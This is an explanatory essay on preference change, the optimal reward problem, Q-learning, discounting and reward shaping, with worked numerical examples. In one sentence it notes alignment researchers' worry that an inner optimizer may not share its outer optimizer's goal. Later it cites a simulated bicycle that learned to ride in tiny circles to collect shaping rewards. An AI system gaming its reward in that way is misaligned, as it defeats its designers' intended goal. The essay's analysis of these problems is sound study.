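# Can learning redirect an agent's immediate preferences toward its long-run success?

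## What it means for an agent to change its preferences

In economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between activities, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. It prefers one activity to another if it wants to do the first more. Its preferences together form a preference scale, which ranks everything it could do at a given moment. Economists have mostly taken that ranking as given and studied what agents do with it. But the ranking changes over a lifetime, partly through experience. The question is how far such changes can help an agent that ranks activities by how gratifying they are now, when some of the most gratifying ones harm it later.

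### Three rankings of the same activities

An agent might have a choice between eating a treat and exercising. The treat gives +5 now and −8 later, when the agent feels ill. Exercise gives −1 now, because it is tiring, and +4 later. These numbers are rewards in the sense of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from numerical feedback. An activity's immediate reward is the reward the agent gets when it does the activity, and it can be negative. Ranked by immediate reward, the treat is well above exercise.

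To look further ahead, an agent has to weigh later rewards against present ones. It usually does this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If the factor is 0.9 and the later rewards are one step away, the treat is worth 5 + 0.9 × (−8) = −2.2 and exercise is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. An agent that has tried both activities often enough will have estimates close to these. An activity's learned value is this estimate, built from experience, of its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. Exercise has the higher learned value in this example, but an agent that discounts later rewards heavily enough will still prefer the treat, even when it knows what follows.

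Long-run success differs from the agent's preferences because it is an outside standard that the agent need not care about. A biologist might judge an animal by its survival or offspring, an employer might judge a worker by output, and a designer might judge a machine by how well it does the task it was built for. Here, the standard is years of good health.

| | Immediate reward | Learned value (discount factor 0.9) | Effect on health |
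|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | +5 | −2.2 | Harmful |
| Exercise | −1 | +2.6 | Beneficial |

Learned value agrees with health in this table only because the agent receives the harm as a reward of −8. If the damage never affected its reward, it would not affect the agent's learned values either, however many treats the agent ate. So whether learning can align immediate reward and learned value with long-run success is an open question, not a matter of definition.

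### Learning about consequences and changing tastes

Suppose the agent initially values the treat at +5 and exercise at −1 because it hasn't yet learned what either leads to. Some weeks later it regularly chooses exercise. What explains the change?

The agent may have learned about the −8 and the +4. In that case its tastes, meaning its likings for activities in themselves, have not changed, and it enjoys the treat as much as ever. Or its tastes may have changed: it likes sweets less, so a treat now gives it only +1 immediately, and it has come to enjoy exercise, which now gives it +2 immediately. An observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell which of these happened.

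Changing the consequences would distinguish the two cases, for example with a pill that cancels the −8. If the agent had only learned about consequences, the treat would now be worth 5 and exercise 2.6, so it would go back to treats. If its tastes had changed, the treat would be worth 1 and exercise 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so it would keep exercising.

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns only about consequences. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, places the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. The learning rule adjusts the agent's estimates of what follows an activity but does not change the rewards. In other models, a surprising result can change how much the agent likes an activity.

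Philosophers make nearly the same distinction with the words "extrinsic" and "intrinsic". *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who prefers fish to meat, without liking fish any better, because they believe that avoiding meat lowers cholesterol. This preference is extrinsic because it depends on a belief about what an option leads to. An intrinsic preference doesn't depend on such a belief, so a terminally ill person can still prefer to be healthy. The paper also connects the distinction to the mathematics. A reward function, which assigns a number to each state of affairs, represents intrinsic preferences. Extrinsic preferences are represented by expected utility, which adds up the rewards of the states an action might lead to, weighting each by its probability given the agent's evidence and discounting it for delay. New evidence changes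 the probabilities and therefore the extrinsic preferences, while in the classical theory the reward function stays fixed.

Cadilhac and colleagues think an agent's immediate preferences do sometimes change, and they give the example of a smoker. She prefers smoking to not smoking, but she also prefers a peaceful, healthy life to one in which her friends nag her, and she believes she cannot have both. She decides that peace matters more and gives up cigarettes, though she still craves them. After some months the craving turns into an aversion. She quit because she weighed one want against another in light of a belief, but the aversion came without any new belief or discovery. Cadilhac and colleagues suggest that a change in her habits may have produced it. The story is a familiar one, but it is an invented illustration, not an experiment. Her taste changed after she had made a choice for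 its consequences, and that order matters for the treat and the exercise.

An attitude's origin does not settle which kind it is now. The 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a rich man who grew up poor and dislikes luxury goods. If he dislikes them because he believes that buying them will ruin him, seeing his bank balance should end the dislike. But the dislike may have become a trait. He may then agree that he can afford luxury goods and still dislike them, even if the dislike began years ago as a reasonable fear of hunger.

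Learning, in the ordinary sense of gaining new information, can change both derived and fundamental preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli draw this distinction in *Preference Change*, a 2023 book with the same title as Cadilhac and colleagues' paper. They call a preference derived if another preference and a belief justify it, and fundamental if nothing of the kind does. Someone who hears that the lottery ticket on the left is the winner, and at once prefers it to the one on the right, has changed a derived preference, because they wanted a winning ticket all along. Strohmaier and Messerli also describe an outgoing person who loses interest in social events after receiving a letter about the death of a loved one. That person's fundamental preference has changed, since the letter gave them no reason to believe that parties lead to anything bad. The two kinds of change differ in whether the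 information works through a belief about what the activity brings.

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that some preferences must be fundamental. A chain of justifications either stops somewhere, runs in a circle or goes on forever, but a finite mind cannot hold an endless chain, and a circle justifies nothing. They are answering a doubt raised by the philosopher Richard Bradley's point that even a liking for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Their argument seems right, although it does not identify which preferences are fundamental. Many preferences are probably mixed. A runner may enjoy running and also run for the sake of health, and would run somewhat less if a pill gave the same health benefits.

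### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

Economists have even doubted that tastes change at all. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar across people, and look for differences in prices and incomes to explain differences in behaviour. In their view, economists who attribute behaviour to a change of taste have given up on explaining it.

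The proposal needs some machinery, since people plainly do come to want things they once ignored. Stigler and Becker suppose that people do not want market goods as such. They want "commodities", which they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. Music appreciation is one. The amount M that a listener produces depends on the time t spent listening and on a stock S of "music capital", which includes training and the effects of past listening:

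M = M(t, S), with utility U = U(M, Z),

where Z stands for all other commodities and the function U never changes. Each hour of listening adds to S, and a larger S makes later hours yield more appreciation. The cost of a unit of appreciation falls, and so the listener consumes more of it. Alfred Marshall, an earlier economist, had described this as a taste that grows stronger with exposure. On Stigler and Becker's account the listener has only become better at listening.

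In harmful addiction, by contrast, past consumption depletes the capital that produces the commodity. Heroin is an input to a commodity Stigler and Becker call euphoria, and each further unit of euphoria costs more as the capital shrinks. The user therefore consumes less euphoria, but heroin use still grows if the user's demand for euphoria responds little to its cost. For example, if a unit of euphoria took one dose at first and now takes two, a user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 goes from 10 doses to 16. Stigler and Becker conclude that this insensitivity to cost makes the drug addictive, whereas most people would say that addiction makes users insensitive to cost. By "harmful" they mean only that past consumption depletes the capital. By their reckoning, a user who accurately foresaw all of these effects and took heroin anyway would be worse off if somebody stopped him.

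The same treatment works for exercise. A beginner finds running unpleasant and a year later enjoys it. A friend would say the runner has acquired a taste for running. Stigler and Becker could say the runner always wanted the same commodity, perhaps a feeling of vigour, and practice has made it easier to produce. The imaginary pill does not distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the runner will keep running.

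In a footnote, Stigler and Becker add that a consistent application of stable preferences rules out discounting, so the agent should give a later reward the same weight as a present one. With a discount factor of 1, the treat is worth −3 and exercise +3. Such an agent would never choose the treat over exercise if it knew the consequences, so anyone who does must either be ignorant of them or face drawbacks that the example leaves out. This is hard to reconcile with the many people who eat a treat knowing what it will do to them.

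Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their fixed-taste thesis directly, and they ask economists to judge it by how much it explains. Strohmaier and Messerli apply this test. A model that allows tastes to change normally includes the fixed-taste model as a special case, so the fixed-taste model can't be more general and its advantage has to be simplicity. It loses much of that simplicity once it needs a hidden commodity, a stock of capital and a special assumption about demand for each awkward case. Drugs are particularly hard for it to explain. Heroin acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are states of the nervous system, it would be surprising if heroin left all of them unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds the milder examples of feeding, which follows blood sugar, and sexual behaviour, which follows hormones, though people can resist both. Becker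 himself later extended the approach, in *Accounting for Tastes*, to preferences that depend on past behaviour.

So the strong thesis looks wrong, but it is still useful as a caution. Strohmaier and Messerli admit that a change of taste is easy to invoke, and before concluding that learning has produced a new taste, one should check whether better information, more skill or a lower cost would explain the same behaviour.

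An agent whose tastes can change may foresee a change and wonder whether to let it happen. *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (Spohn, 2009) gives two examples, which Cadilhac and colleagues retell. In the first, someone excited about an expensive holiday can book tonight or wait until morning, with an even chance that by then the trip will no longer seem worth the price. In the second, someone at an overpriced market can walk on or listen to the hawkers, with an even chance that they will talk him into buying. It seems wise to wait in the first case and walk on in the second, yet the two decision trees are identical. Cadilhac and colleagues think the trees omit a preference to be the sort of agent who does not act on impulse. Whether or not they are right, a preference is not better just because it came later. Calling a change an improvement requires a standard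 independent of both the old preference and the new one, and long-run success can be that standard.

### Satiation, habituation and habit

An agent's rankings can also change simply because time passes, even if the agent has learned nothing about consequences and acquired no lasting new taste. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. No constant discount factor fits both choices. If the person still prefers one apple today to two tomorrow when day 50 arrives, they will no longer want to wait for the second apple.

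Satiation is the temporary fall in an activity's reward as the agent meets the need it serves. The third treat of the afternoon may give a reward of +1 instead of +5, and the agent may prefer exercise for an hour or two. By the next day the agent is hungry again and the treat's reward is back to +5.

Habituation is the fall in felt reward as the agent comes to expect what it regularly gets. An agent that has had a treat every day for a year may get less than +5 from today's treat, even on an empty stomach. A night's sleep will not restore the lost reward, because the agent will still expect the treat when it wakes.

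A habit differs from a change in preferences because it is an action that the agent performs automatically, without weighing the alternatives, and it need not involve any change in reward. Stigler and Becker explain habits as a way to save on the cost of making decisions. Their example is a shopper who searches for a good price and then keeps returning to the same seller. Let C be the cost of a search, p the price of the good, and δ the rate at which the price rises with each purchase after a search. The best number of purchases between searches is then roughly √(2C/(δp)). If a search costs twice as much as the good and the price rises by 1% with each purchase, the shopper should make about 20 purchases before searching again.

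Economists use "habit formation" to mean that past consumption changes the utility of present consumption. It can raise or lower that utility, so the term covers more than habituation. Someone who eats dessert every night may fetch it without thinking, which is a habit, and may barely enjoy it, which is habituation. If years of desserts have also made them miserable on an evening without one, an economist would call that habit formation.

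## Why immediate reward and long-run success come apart

In the earlier example, the treat gives +5 before the agent has learned anything about it. Evolution sets this kind of reward in an animal, and a designer sets it in a machine. Neither can tailor rewards to every situation an agent will meet, so both tend to reward things that usually accompany success. When those things no longer accompany success, an agent can earn high rewards while doing badly by the outside standard.

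### An outer search and an inner search

In 2010, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, described this as two nested searches. The outer search runs over many lifetimes and selects the reward function, which determines what gives the agent reward and how much. The inner search runs within one lifetime, as the agent learns which behaviour brings the most reward in its environment under that fixed reward function. Psychologists call built-in rewards primary and learned predictions of them secondary, terms that correspond to immediate reward and learned value respectively.

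Long-run success here means fitness, a score for an agent's whole life. In nature it is roughly the number of offspring, and in the simulations below it is usually the amount of food eaten. The outer search can build in a reward for eating, because food matters in every life, but each agent has to learn where the food is, because the location differs from one life to the next.

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, describe an outer optimizer that produces an inner one. According to the LessWrong post *Two notions of a goal*, they worry that the inner optimizer typically does not share the outer one's measure of success.

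The psychologist Clark Hull thought that animals are born liking only relief from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and learn to like other things by associating them with that relief. But hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and even crossed electrified grids to do it. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that animals like exploring only because it has led to food in the past, as Hull could have argued. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a connection. And a learned liking fades unless the activity keeps leading to what made it attractive, whereas exploration keeps its appeal. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding because it helped animals reproduce. The experiments support the claim that the liking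 is built in, but the evolutionary reason for it is inferred from how useful exploration is.

Theories that derive reward from the body's needs still have to explain what sets the target levels for those needs. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that these theories, too, ultimately rely on evolution to set them.

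### The optimal reward problem

Suppose a designer has a particular learner A and can choose its reward function r from some set R. The learner will live in an environment E drawn from a distribution P. Its life produces a history h, which the designer scores with a fitness function F. The optimal reward problem is to find

r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩.

The best reward function in the set is the one that gives the learner the highest average score over many lifetimes, each in a randomly drawn environment. That score also depends on how the learner learns, so a quick learner and a slow one may need different rewards in the same environment.

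One candidate is to reward fitness directly, for example with 1 for each child and 0 for everything else. If R includes this fitness-based reward, r* by definition scores at least as high as it does, and whether r* scores higher depends on the learner.

Immediate reward and long-run success would not diverge for a perfect agent. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about its expected number of descendants. Agents that lack this understanding do better if they also care about eating and sex. Singh and colleagues add that a learner with enough time, in an unchanging world that it could represent properly, would eventually find the best behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward. But fitness depends on the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning, and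 a short-lived agent may die before it finds that behaviour.

Learning is also harder when success is rare and delayed. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program that receives a reward only at the end of a game. The program might learn faster if it also received a reward for taking the opponent's queen, even though its designer doesn't care about queens. But that reward could also lead it to take a queen and lose the game.

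### Why limited learners benefit from other rewards

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tested a case in which success depends on something that has no value in itself. A simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best of 3,240 reward functions gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, so thirst added 0.04 to a hungry agent's penalty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that agents stayed well watered but had low fitness.

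The agent in the 2010 paper was limited by what it could see. It searched for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, visible only when the agent was standing on it. The agent planned with a model that treated its current observation as the whole situation, so it kept predicting food where it had found food before.

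Singh and colleagues let the reward function combine eating with doing something the agent had not done lately, measured as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. They compared the best combination with a reward for eating alone and with an agent that moved at random.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on not having done it lately | Mean worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
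|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and did far worse than chance. The agent that ate the most worms received an immediate reward of 0.147 for eating a worm and about six times as much, 0.989 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89, for taking an action it had last taken 10 steps earlier.

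Delay can favour such rewards even when the agent sees everything it needs. In another of the 2010 experiments, food appeared in two boxes, and it escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening a closed box. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not gain fitness in that half. The best reward function still penalised opening a box less than most other hungry states, at −0.01 instead of −0.05. Agents with this reward spent the first half running between the boxes and opening them, so they had already learned how to reach and open the boxes when the food appeared.

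### How the best reward depends on length of life

Sorg's dissertation contains an experiment that varies only how much time the agent has to act. The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. It can eat worms where it finds them, but for each fish it eats, it has to carry over a new worm without eating it. A worm adds 0.04 to the agent's score and a fish adds 1, so one fish is worth 25 worms.

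Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, keeping the designer's standard the same, and searched for the best reward function at each length. With these reward functions, the agent got almost all of its score from worms in lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, and from fish in lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more.

The reason is that fishing takes time to learn, about 12,000 steps with the reward that worked best for a life of 26,000. Let b be the score per step from worms, f the score per step from fishing, L the time needed to learn to fish and T the length of life. If finding the worms takes almost no time, worms bring in about bT and fishing brings in f(T − L). Fishing is then better when

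T > L × f/(f − b).

With L at 12,000 and the switch at about 25,500, this rough formula implies that a trained agent scores slightly less than twice as fast from fishing as from worms. This ratio is plausible given the long walk between the corners.

The search might only have found a more convenient way of writing the same goal, because adding a constant to every reward can make a new learner explore more without changing the designer's goal. To test this, Sorg also searched for the best constant to add to the true score for each lifespan. The unrestricted search still found a better reward for every lifespan. Its advantage was small for short lives and about 450 points for lives of more than 40,000 steps.

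### Leaving the search to natural selection

Singh, Sorg and their colleagues tested thousands of reward functions by computer. Their results show what a good reward looks like for a given learner, but not that natural selection would find one. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) had already asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They combined evolution and learning in one algorithm and tested it in an artificial world of adaptive and non-adaptive organisms. The combination was better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit to test its long-term stability.

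According to Singh and colleagues, Ackley and Littman evolved secondary rewards directly. Their organisms did not inherit a reward function of the kind Sorg searched for. Each began life with an evaluation of its situation that it would otherwise have had to build from experience, and that it could use to guide its learning. Some inherited guidance of this kind seems necessary. An animal's senses supply a huge amount of information, but, as *Learning and evolution* notes, this information encodes only very indirectly how well the animal is doing at any moment.

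A population can survive without having the best possible reward functions. Hamidi and Deacon stress that organisms often only have to meet a threshold, so evolution produces many solutions that are good enough. This is a good reason not to read r* as a description of real animals. It is a weaker objection to the argument about proxies, because Singh and colleagues need to claim only that some reward functions do better than others.

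Hamidi and Deacon also argue that a single number cannot express some goals. Suppose an animal should gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of being eaten at or below 5% a day. Foraging all day brings 1 unit of food at a risk of 10%, and hiding brings neither food nor risk. The best plan is to forage on half the days, chosen at random. If the reward is food minus λ times risk, foraging is worth 1 − 0.1λ and hiding is worth 0. The animal should then always forage if λ is below 10 and always hide if λ is above 10. At exactly 10, every plan is equally good, so no choice of λ makes the half-and-half plan the only best one.

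A designer can sometimes avoid proxies by computing the reward from fitness. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each simulated agent a string of genes and rewarded it for the success of those genes in any agent that carried them. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by h, the share of genes they had in common. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, it changes the player's reward by hb − c. Cooperating therefore increases the player's reward when hb > c, which matches Hamilton's rule in biology.

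The agents learned to behave this way in a group of 64, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes. An agent's willingness to cooperate with another depended on how many genes they shared. Under the rule, an agent should cooperate with any other that shares at least four of its six genes if the benefit is twice the cost. When Rosseau and colleagues rewarded agents only for their own payoffs, every agent refused to cooperate. But the agents in this experiment saw the result of each move immediately, so they didn't need to look ahead. Learning from a reward based on fitness is much harder when success is rare and comes late.

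### Sugar and the changed environment

The optimal reward is the best one on average over the distribution P. This definition doesn't limit how badly that reward can perform in an environment outside P.

The taste for sugar is a familiar example of how immediate reward and long-run success can diverge. The usual evolutionary account is that sweet food was scarce for our ancestors and sweetness was a good sign of energy. An inherited liking for it would have led them to ripe fruit even if they knew nothing about nutrition. People still have this liking in places where sweet food is cheap and always available.

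Suppose that eating q sweet portions a day changes health by 6q − q², and that each portion gives an immediate reward of 5. An agent that can never find more than two portions eats both and gains 8 in health, the most it can. There would be no selection pressure to make the tenth portion less rewarding, since no agent ever eats that many. If the same agent can then get ten portions, it eats them all. Its immediate reward rises from 10 to 50, but its health changes by −40. A less capable agent that found only three would do better, gaining 9. Real appetites fall as people fill up, which limits the damage but doesn't remove it.

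Sorg's agents show a milder form of the problem. The reward that was best for a life of 25,000 steps leads an agent to settle on eating worms. If that agent lives to 50,000 steps, it keeps eating worms long after it would have been worth learning to fish, because its reward was chosen for a shorter life.

### What learning can repair when the reward is fixed

An agent can learn to avoid something it still likes, but only if the harm gives it a negative reward. This lets it cope with many environments it did not evolve in, but it cannot learn this way from harm that comes after its last chance to choose differently.

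Evolution made the taste for sugar part of the reward itself, so people find each new portion pleasant. A few years of bad results would erase the taste if it were instead like the hints used in reward shaping, a reinforcement learning technique that adds to the reward without changing which behaviour is best. Singh and colleagues report a proof by Wiewiora that such hints are equivalent to starting the learner with different value estimates, which experience eventually overwrites.

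Information about a distant harm can help if it causes an unpleasant feeling now. Someone who has read about diabetes may feel afraid while reaching for a third dessert. This helps only if the person's inherited rewards already make that sort of fear unpleasant, and only if the fear outweighs the pleasure of the dessert, which is also an inherited reward.

The reward function itself might change within an agent's life. Hamidi and Deacon discuss Darwinian neurodynamics, a set of hypotheses in which patterns of brain activity copy themselves with variations and compete. They suggest that some of these patterns could encode reward functions. The outer search would then run partly inside a single brain, and an agent might replace a harmful taste without generations of selection. This is a conjecture, and they offer no experiment in which the mechanism repairs a harmful taste. The mechanism would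 also need a way to select which patterns get copied. If the brain kept whichever reward function felt best, the taste for sugar would probably survive.

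## Learning from delayed consequences

An agent can learn to choose exercise over a treat even if the treat always gives the same +5, because learning changes the value it assigns to each activity, and that value includes later rewards. Q-learning is one of the simplest methods for learning such values. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each activity in each situation and corrects the estimates by trial and error, without needing a description of how its world works. The computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced the method in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that under certain conditions the estimates approach the correct values.

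### The Q-learning update

Let Q(s, a) be the agent's current estimate for doing activity a in situation s. The agent does a, receives the reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′. It then changes the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

Here γ is the discount factor, and max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest estimate among the activities open to the agent in the new situation. So r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) is a new estimate, made from one reward the agent has received and one guess about what follows. The bracketed term is the surprise, or prediction error, which is the new estimate minus the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the surprise that the agent adds to its old estimate.

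Suppose the −8 comes one step after the treat and the +4 comes one step after exercise. All estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. On each pass, the agent tries each activity once and waits for its consequence.

On the first pass, the agent eats the treat and gets +5. Its estimate for the situation that follows is still 0, so the treat's value moves halfway from 0 to 5, reaching 2.5. Then the agent feels ill, and its estimate for the situation after a treat moves halfway from 0 to −8, reaching −4. The treat's value is still 2.5 because the agent updated it before the illness. On the second pass, the new estimate for the treat is 5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 1.4, so the treat's value moves halfway from 2.5 to 1.4, reaching 1.95.

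| Pass | Situation after treat | Treat | Situation after exercise | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2.50 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −6 | 1.95 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | −7 | 0.775 | 3.5 | 0.925 |
| 4 | −7.5 | −0.26 | 3.75 | 1.54 |
| 5 | −7.75 | −1.01 | 3.875 | 1.96 |
| Limit | −8 | −2.2 | 4 | 2.6 |

The order flips on the third pass. The treat still gives +5 and exercise still gives −1 at the moment the agent does them.

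Watkins and Dayan's proof requires bounded rewards and an agent that tries every activity in every situation infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry in the table must also shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. A fixed rate of 0.5 breaks this last condition. That does no harm here because the rewards are certain, but if the treat made the agent ill only on some days, the treat's estimated value would keep fluctuating. The proof also assumes a separate entry for every combination of situation and activity. According to Watkins and Dayan, Q-learning may not converge correctly without such a table, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for an animal that has to generalise from one situation to another.

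### How patient the agent has to be

If the later rewards come k steps after the activity, the treat is worth 5 − 8γᵏ and exercise is worth −1 + 4γᵏ. Exercise has the higher value when

−1 + 4γᵏ > 5 − 8γᵏ, which simplifies to γᵏ > 0.5.

To come to prefer exercise, the agent must therefore have a discount factor above 0.5 if the delay is one step, and above 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933, if it is ten steps. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will come to prefer exercise if the delay is six steps or fewer. If the delay is ten steps, its estimates settle at about 2.21 for the treat and 0.39 for exercise. These estimates are correct for its discount factor, and more experience will not change their order.

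Short steps make the threshold look more demanding than it is. If each step is a day and the consequences come after twenty years, the daily discount factor must exceed about 0.9999, which is equivalent to about 0.966 a year and doesn't require extraordinary patience. All of this assumes that the agent discounts each step by the same factor, whereas people often discount the near future more steeply.

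### Trying the activity that looks worse

The agent in the table tried both activities on every pass. An agent that chooses for itself tends to pick the activity with the highest estimate, which after one pass is clearly the treat.

In this example, an agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimated value does eventually learn to prefer exercise. Suppose it starts with the treat. After four treats, it values the treat at −0.26, below the 0 it still assigns to exercise, so it exercises once. It finds exercise unpleasant and lowers that estimate to −0.5. A fifth treat lowers the treat's estimated value to −1.01, so the agent exercises again. This time its estimate for exercise rises to 0.15, and it keeps exercising from then on.

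The agent found exercise only because treats were so bad for it. If the delayed harm of a treat were 4 instead of 8, the treat's correct value would be 5 − 3.6 = 1.4, still well below the 2.6 for exercise. But the treat's estimate would never fall below 0, so the agent would have no reason to try exercise, or to try it again after one bad experience, and would eat treats forever. A moderately harmful habit can therefore be harder to unlearn than a severely harmful one.

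A common remedy is to make the agent choose at random occasionally, say on one occasion in ten. If half of these random choices are exercise, it will exercise about once in every twenty occasions. It must try exercise four times before it rates it above the treat, so the change takes about 80 occasions. This exploration doesn't spoil the agent's estimates, because the update assumes that the agent will next choose the activity it rates highest, even if it actually chooses another.

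### Surviving the harmful activity

Repeated trials are a bad way to learn about anything that might kill the agent. In the original example, the agent eats three treats before its preference order flips. If each treat carried a 10% risk of death, about 27% of agents would die from eating them.

Simulated agents can learn from fatal mistakes. Watkins and Dayan's proof does not require each episode to begin where the previous one ended, so a programmer can restart an agent after it dies with its estimates intact. The programmer still has to attach a penalty to death. If a fatal treat gave +5 and ended the episode without a penalty, the agent would learn to value it at +5. Animals cannot restart, so to avoid fatal harms they have to depend on something other than their own trial and error, such as a built-in aversion, an early symptom that is unpleasant but not fatal, or what they learn from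 others.

### Connecting a cause with its late effect

In reinforcement learning, working out which earlier activity caused a later reward is called temporal credit assignment. This was easy in the worked example because the agent was always in a recognisable "after treat" situation when it fell ill.

A longer delay slows learning even if the agent can tell every intermediate step apart, because a reward's effect on the value estimates moves back only one step per pass. If the −8 comes ten steps after the treat, it does not affect the treat's estimated value until the eleventh pass, and by then the agent values the treat at almost exactly 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, which is high enough for the agent to eventually value exercise more than the treat, that change happens on pass 26. Q-learning took only three passes when the delay was one step.

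Mixing up the causes is worse. Suppose the agent eats a treat and exercises every day, and the next day feels the combined effect of −8 + 4 = −4 without knowing how much came from each activity. If it attributes the whole −4 to each, it values the treat at 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 and exercise at −1 − 3.6 = −4.6. The agent can correct these values only by doing one activity without the other on some days.

Animals make mistakes of this kind. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, cites experiments in which animals became very unreliable at linking food pellets to their consequences when nutritious and non-nutritious pellets came less than two minutes apart. Some learning methods shorten the wait by crediting each reward directly to recent activities, giving the most recent ones more credit. Dayan doubts that this is enough for food, because such methods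 can add a great deal of noise over a gap as long as the one between eating and digesting.

### Planning from a model of the world

An agent can also learn a model of what each activity leads to and use it to calculate which activity is best. After one treat and one session of exercise, a planning agent would know what follows each of them and could immediately calculate their values as −2.2 and 2.6, while the Q-learner would still be at 2.5 and −0.5. The planning agent could also add facts to its model that it has not experienced, such as a doctor's warning about the twentieth year of treats. A learner that uses only its own rewards cannot make use of that warning.

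Planning has its own drawback, since an early model is often wrong. If treats cause illness on only half of days, an agent whose first treat did no harm would plan as though treats were harmless. Watkins and Dayan warn that acting as if the current model were accurate "costs dearly in the early stages of learning". They also point out that Q-learning and planning lie on a continuum. An agent that remembers its experiences can run the Q-learning update on them repeatedly without taking new actions. In the limit, this gives the same answers as planning from a model built from those experiences.

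The two kinds of agent also respond differently when the consequences change. If a planner is told about the imaginary pill that cancels the −8, it will immediately value the treat at 5 and go back to it. A Q-learner that has settled on −2.2 cannot use this information. It would have to eat four more treats to raise the treat's value to 2.75, above the 2.6 for exercise, and it may never eat them because the treat looks so unattractive. An observer who used the pill to test whether this agent's tastes had changed would wrongly conclude that they had. The test is reliable only for agents that plan, or that have had enough time with the pill to relearn.

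### Hints that leave the best choice unchanged

If the true reward comes late, a designer can add other rewards along the way, but these can mislead the agent. Dayan mentions a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in tiny circles because of the extra rewards its designers had added to help it.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how reward shaping can avoid this. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each situation, called its potential, which works as a guess at how promising the situation is. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

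F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole episode, most of these extra rewards cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a situation and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, and after discounting the two amounts are equal. If the final situation has a potential of 0, only −Φ of the starting situation remains. The agent's actions don't affect that amount, so the extra rewards cannot change which course of action is best.

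Suppose the designer sets the potential at −8 after a treat, +4 after exercise and 0 everywhere else. The treat then gives an immediate reward of 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, exercise gives −1 + 3.6 = 2.6, and neither gives any reward later. Q-learning therefore correctly ranks exercise above the treat on the first pass.

A bad hint slows learning. If the potential after a treat is +10 and all the others are 0, the treat gives 5 + 9 = 14 immediately, but −8 − 10 = −18 on the next step. Its correct value is still 14 + 0.9 × (−18) = −2.2, but the agent's preference now flips on the fifth pass instead of the third. A plain bonus of 9 for eating the treat, with no later deduction, would instead raise the treat's value to 6.8, and the agent would be right, by its own rewards, to choose it every time.

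Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive factor, can make the wrong behaviour optimal in some environment. Even so, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that don't guarantee the optimal behaviour stays the same.

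### Liking as an early estimate

Dayan thinks the pleasure of eating may be a hint of this kind. An animal needs nutrition, but its gut takes a long time to signal how nutritious a food was. Taste gives an immediate estimate, which is usually good. If the estimate is wrong, the gut's later signal should override it.

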